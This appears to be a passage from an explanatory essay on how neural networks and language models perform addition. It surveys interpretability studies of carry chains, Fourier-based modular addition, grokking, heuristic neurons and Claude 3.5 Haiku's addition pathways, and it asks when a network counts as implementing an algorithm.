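Step 4 ignores the units, so if the account is right, the model should fail on long carries. In 445 + 555, the units make 10, and the tens and hundreds each make 9, so the carry has to pass through two columns to reach the thousands. The four steps give a thousands digit of 0 instead of 1. Quirke and Barez found that the model had high loss on such questions, although it could handle 45 + 55. With random digits, this problem affects the thousands digit in only about 0.45 percent of questions, so it would barely show in average accuracy.

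The model therefore has something like a chain of adders whose carries travel only a short way. Some of its steps may themselves be tables. The three heads' results can combine in 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 ways, and Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP layer memorized the right digit for each, though they acknowledge they haven't proved it. But a 60-row table that helps answer 10 billion questions is very different from a table that stores all 10 billion answers. Even a full adder can be written as a table with eight rows. So finding a table inside a network doesn't show that the network lacks an algorithm. We also need to know how much of the task the table covers and how often the network reuses it.

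### From a recurrent network to a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, found a rule that repeats for every column in a recurrent network. Their method, MIPS, turns small networks into Python programs:

1. It trains networks of various sizes and looks for the smallest one that performs the task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the network's weights while trying to preserve its accuracy.
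3. It groups the hidden activations into clusters, treats each cluster as a state, and labels the states with bits or whole numbers.
4. It lists how each input moves the network from one state to another, then searches for a short formula that reproduces the list.

In the network for binary addition, 10,000 hidden activations formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The resulting program loops over the columns. At each column, it XORs the two digits and the stored carry to get the output, and sets the new carry to 1 if the three add up to more than 1. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a verification tool, to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

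MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 by writing programs from examples, but it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in its 30 failures, MIPS could not extract a program from a network that had learned the task. It failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7. It also failed when the networks stored information in continuous values, as in finding the most frequent number in a list.

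The proof applies only to the program, which treats each cluster as one exact state. The network's activations vary slightly within each cluster, and if these variations grew over a very long sum, the network could fail where the program succeeds.

The program also doesn't show which gates the network uses within each step. MIPS wrote the carry as "the three add up to more than 1", rather than with AND and OR, because it chooses the shortest formula it finds. It labels the states the same way, trying all 24 ways of labelling four clusters with two bits and keeping whichever gives the shortest program. The evidence that the network uses a carry and a loop is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it uses any particular gates.

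### Addition by rotation

A network can also learn a general method that has no gates in it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data covered 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

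The network treats numbers as angles. For a given frequency k, it represents a by the sine and cosine of 2πka/113, and does the same for b. It then combines them with standard identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

to get the sine and cosine for a + b. Finally, it scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 when c is correct.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would nearly tie with the correct one. At k = 14, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five main frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, the wrong answer would total about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

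Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. They also removed ten directions from the MLP activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, which made the network worse than random guessing.

The network had memorized its training examples before it learned this method. To follow the change, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at different points in training and measured performance on the training examples:

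- Until about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized, and its performance didn't depend on the five frequencies.
- From 1,400 to 9,400 passes, it came to depend on them more and more, but still did badly on new pairs.
- From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, weight decay removed most of what it had memorized, and it began to answer new pairs correctly.

A network can contain both a stored table and a general method, and its answers on the training examples won't show which one it uses. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats memorizing and generalizing circuits as competing within one network.

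The general method is still limited to one modulus. Its first step is itself a table of sines and cosines for each of the 113 numbers, so it cannot handle larger numbers. Different training settings can also lead to different mechanisms for the same task, according to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

A general method can look like a table because researchers analyze it in the wrong coordinates. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to a Fourier analysis designed for addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so we can multiply these numbers by adding exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5 modulo 7. When researchers reorder the numbers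 by exponent, they find a few clear frequencies in the networks' weights, and the networks turn out to multiply by adding exponents.

### Many partial rules in language models

Evidence from large language models is more mixed. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B and found a circuit that preserved 96 percent of the model's performance. In the middle and late MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for high performance on each operation. Results were similar in Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

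Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern and raised the scores of answers that fitted it. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call such a neuron a heuristic and propose that many heuristics together produce the right answer. They matched 91 percent of the top neurons to at least one type of heuristic, although they defined the types themselves and required only a 60 percent overlap.

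Their interventions are stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts that fitted that type by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and usually lowered it less on other prompts. They could also use a prompt's numbers and answer to predict which neurons mattered for it. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage of training they examined.

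Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on neither robust algorithms nor memorization. But a neuron can respond to results between 150 and 180 only if its inputs already carry some information about the result. The interventions show that the model depends on these neurons, but not how it computed the information they respond to.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models, including GPT-J, represent numbers on a generalized helix, a curve that rises with a number's size while circling at regular intervals. They propose that the models add by combining the helices for a and b into one for a + b through rotation, much as the network trained on modular addition does. They describe the components of GPT-J as either building this helix or reading the answer from it.

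Both studies include GPT-J, and their accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to a range of sums could be detecting height along the helix, and one that responds to sums ending in 8 could be detecting a position on a circle. Similarly, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly compute properties such as whether it is even. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism.

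Nikankin and colleagues also point out that their models read each number as a single token. The school method needs separate digits, so models that receive digits one at a time might work differently.

### A reusable table in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by combining a rough estimate with a memorized table. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one pathway that estimates the sum as about 92 and another that computes its last digit. The second pathway uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two pathways give 95.

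This method can avoid carrying because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough pathway narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the last digit identifies it as 95. If the estimate is too far off, combining it with the last digit gives a wrong answer, such as 85 or 105.

When a user asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues did not find this procedure in the model's attribution graph, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence of which algorithm it uses.

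The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum. In one case, the model had to predict the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. Given the journal's founding date, the year was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. So the model has stored a small table but uses it as a step in many tasks, much as people use a memorized addition table when they add on paper.

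Other results suggest that language models' methods don't generalize as well as that procedure. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews earlier work in which models that could add ordinary numbers did poorly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. The symbol errors could come from misreading the symbols rather than from the addition, but the dependence on order is harder to reconcile with a general rule for adding.

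Training and formatting may determine whether a network learns to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers and writes a space before each digit of its answer. At each space, the transformer's activations represent the carry into the next digit, with different carry values arranged around a ring. Studies of large language models have not found a carrying algorithm, and according to the paper, this is because those models' training data never forced them to carry systematically.

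### How strict should the definition be?

On the permissive view, even a single gate is an algorithm, because it meets Knuth's conditions. This view avoids drawing an arbitrary line between a table and a procedure. It also fits how engineers talk, since they describe a chip with a fixed chain of 64 adders as implementing binary addition even though it can't accept a 65th bit. The drawback is that every network with definite answers then implements an algorithm, even one that only memorized its training examples, so saying that a network implements an algorithm adds no information beyond what it outputs.

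On the stricter view, gates amount to an algorithm only if the network reuses steps and correctly answers questions it didn't see in training. This test distinguishes the two phases of Nanda and colleagues' network, which the permissive view would treat alike. But generalization comes in degrees. Quirke and Barez's model handles almost all new five-digit sums but not those with long carries, and Nanda and colleagues' network handles every pair of numbers below 113 but nothing larger.

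Failure on longer inputs doesn't prove that a network lacks the right procedure. People who know how to carry still make mistakes in 50-digit sums. A network might have a correct procedure for adding each column but pair the wrong digits. Researchers could check whether it carries correctly by patching in a different carry at one column and seeing whether the next digit changes as it should.

Reporting which inputs a method covers, which steps the network repeats and which parts are tables is more informative than arguing over the word "algorithm". The stricter view has little to test in the two-neuron XOR network, because the task has only four inputs and the network uses each hidden neuron once. If a recurrent network used the same two neurons for every column, along with the third neuron that handles an incoming carry, the three would form one reusable step in a procedure for adding numbers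 of any length.
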